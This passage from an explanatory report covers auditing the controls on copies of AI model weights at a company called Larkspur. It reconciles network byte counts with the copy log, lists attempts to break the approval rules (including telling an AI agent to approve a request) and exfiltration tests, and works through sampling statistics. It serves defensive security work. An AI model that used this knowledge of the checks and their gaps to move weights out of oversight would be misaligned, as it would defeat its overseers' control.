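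This comparison can find only copies that the storage systems recorded, so the auditors also compare the number of bytes. Sixty-three copies of 2 terabytes come to 126 terabytes, and data sent twice might add 1.3. The network equipment counted 129.2 terabytes, which leaves 1.9 unexplained. That is almost the size of one model, so it needs an urgent investigation even though every line in the copy log has an explanation. Anthropic found that limiting outgoing data required it to understand how data left its systems, which made suspicious transfers easier to detect.

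The network figures must come from people who cannot alter the copy log, or one administrator could make the two agree.

### Trying to break the rules

The auditors also try to get a copy approved improperly. They use a 2-terabyte file of random numbers, protected by the same permissions as the real weights, so that a successful attempt does no harm. The tester

- requests a copy and votes for it from the same account
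- votes again from her administrator account, which belongs to the same person
- tells an AI agent that she controls to approve the request
- asks Jonas to add a new account to the approver group without the approvers' agreement
- changes the file after the approvers have agreed
- sends the approved file to a second destination.

Every attempt should fail and alert somebody. If the system blocks the second account but nobody asks why an employee tried to approve her own request, a real thief could keep trying until he found a gap. The auditors repeat the tests after every change to the approval software, because an update can remove a check without anyone noticing.

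In a further test, testers skip the approval system and try to send the random file out of the data centre by any available route. The draft SL5 standard keeps NIST's requirement for regular tests of this kind. A good result for Larkspur would be that the cap slows the transfer as calculated and the security team notices it within hours.

### What 60 clean samples can prove

Software can match all the copies, but only a person can judge whether a request was justified. Larkspur approves about 250 copies a year, too many to investigate the reason for each in depth. Suppose the auditors choose 60 at random, speak to the people involved and find nothing wrong.

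If a share *p* of approvals is improper, the chance that 60 random ones are all proper is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

If *p* = 5%, the chance of a sample with no failures is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%. This is less than one in 20, so the auditors can reject a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence. If *p* = 4%, the chance is 8.6%, which is too high for them to reject that rate. The exact limit is about 4.9%, so the sample is consistent with any failure rate from zero to nearly 5%.

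A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean samples, which gives 3 / 60 = 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean samples, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, which is as many copies as Larkspur would approve in 12 years.

These figures describe the approval process in general. For one year's 250 copies, the result is slightly better because the auditors have already examined 60 of them. Even so, at 95% confidence, up to ten of the other 190 could be improper. An ordinary office might tolerate ten badly justified expenses, but each improper copy here could contain the whole model. Larkspur should therefore investigate every copy that leaves its own data centres and use sampling only for internal transfers.

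The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every improper approval they see. If they recognise only half, 60 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. Adding some requests with deliberately false reasons to the sample would show how many they miss.
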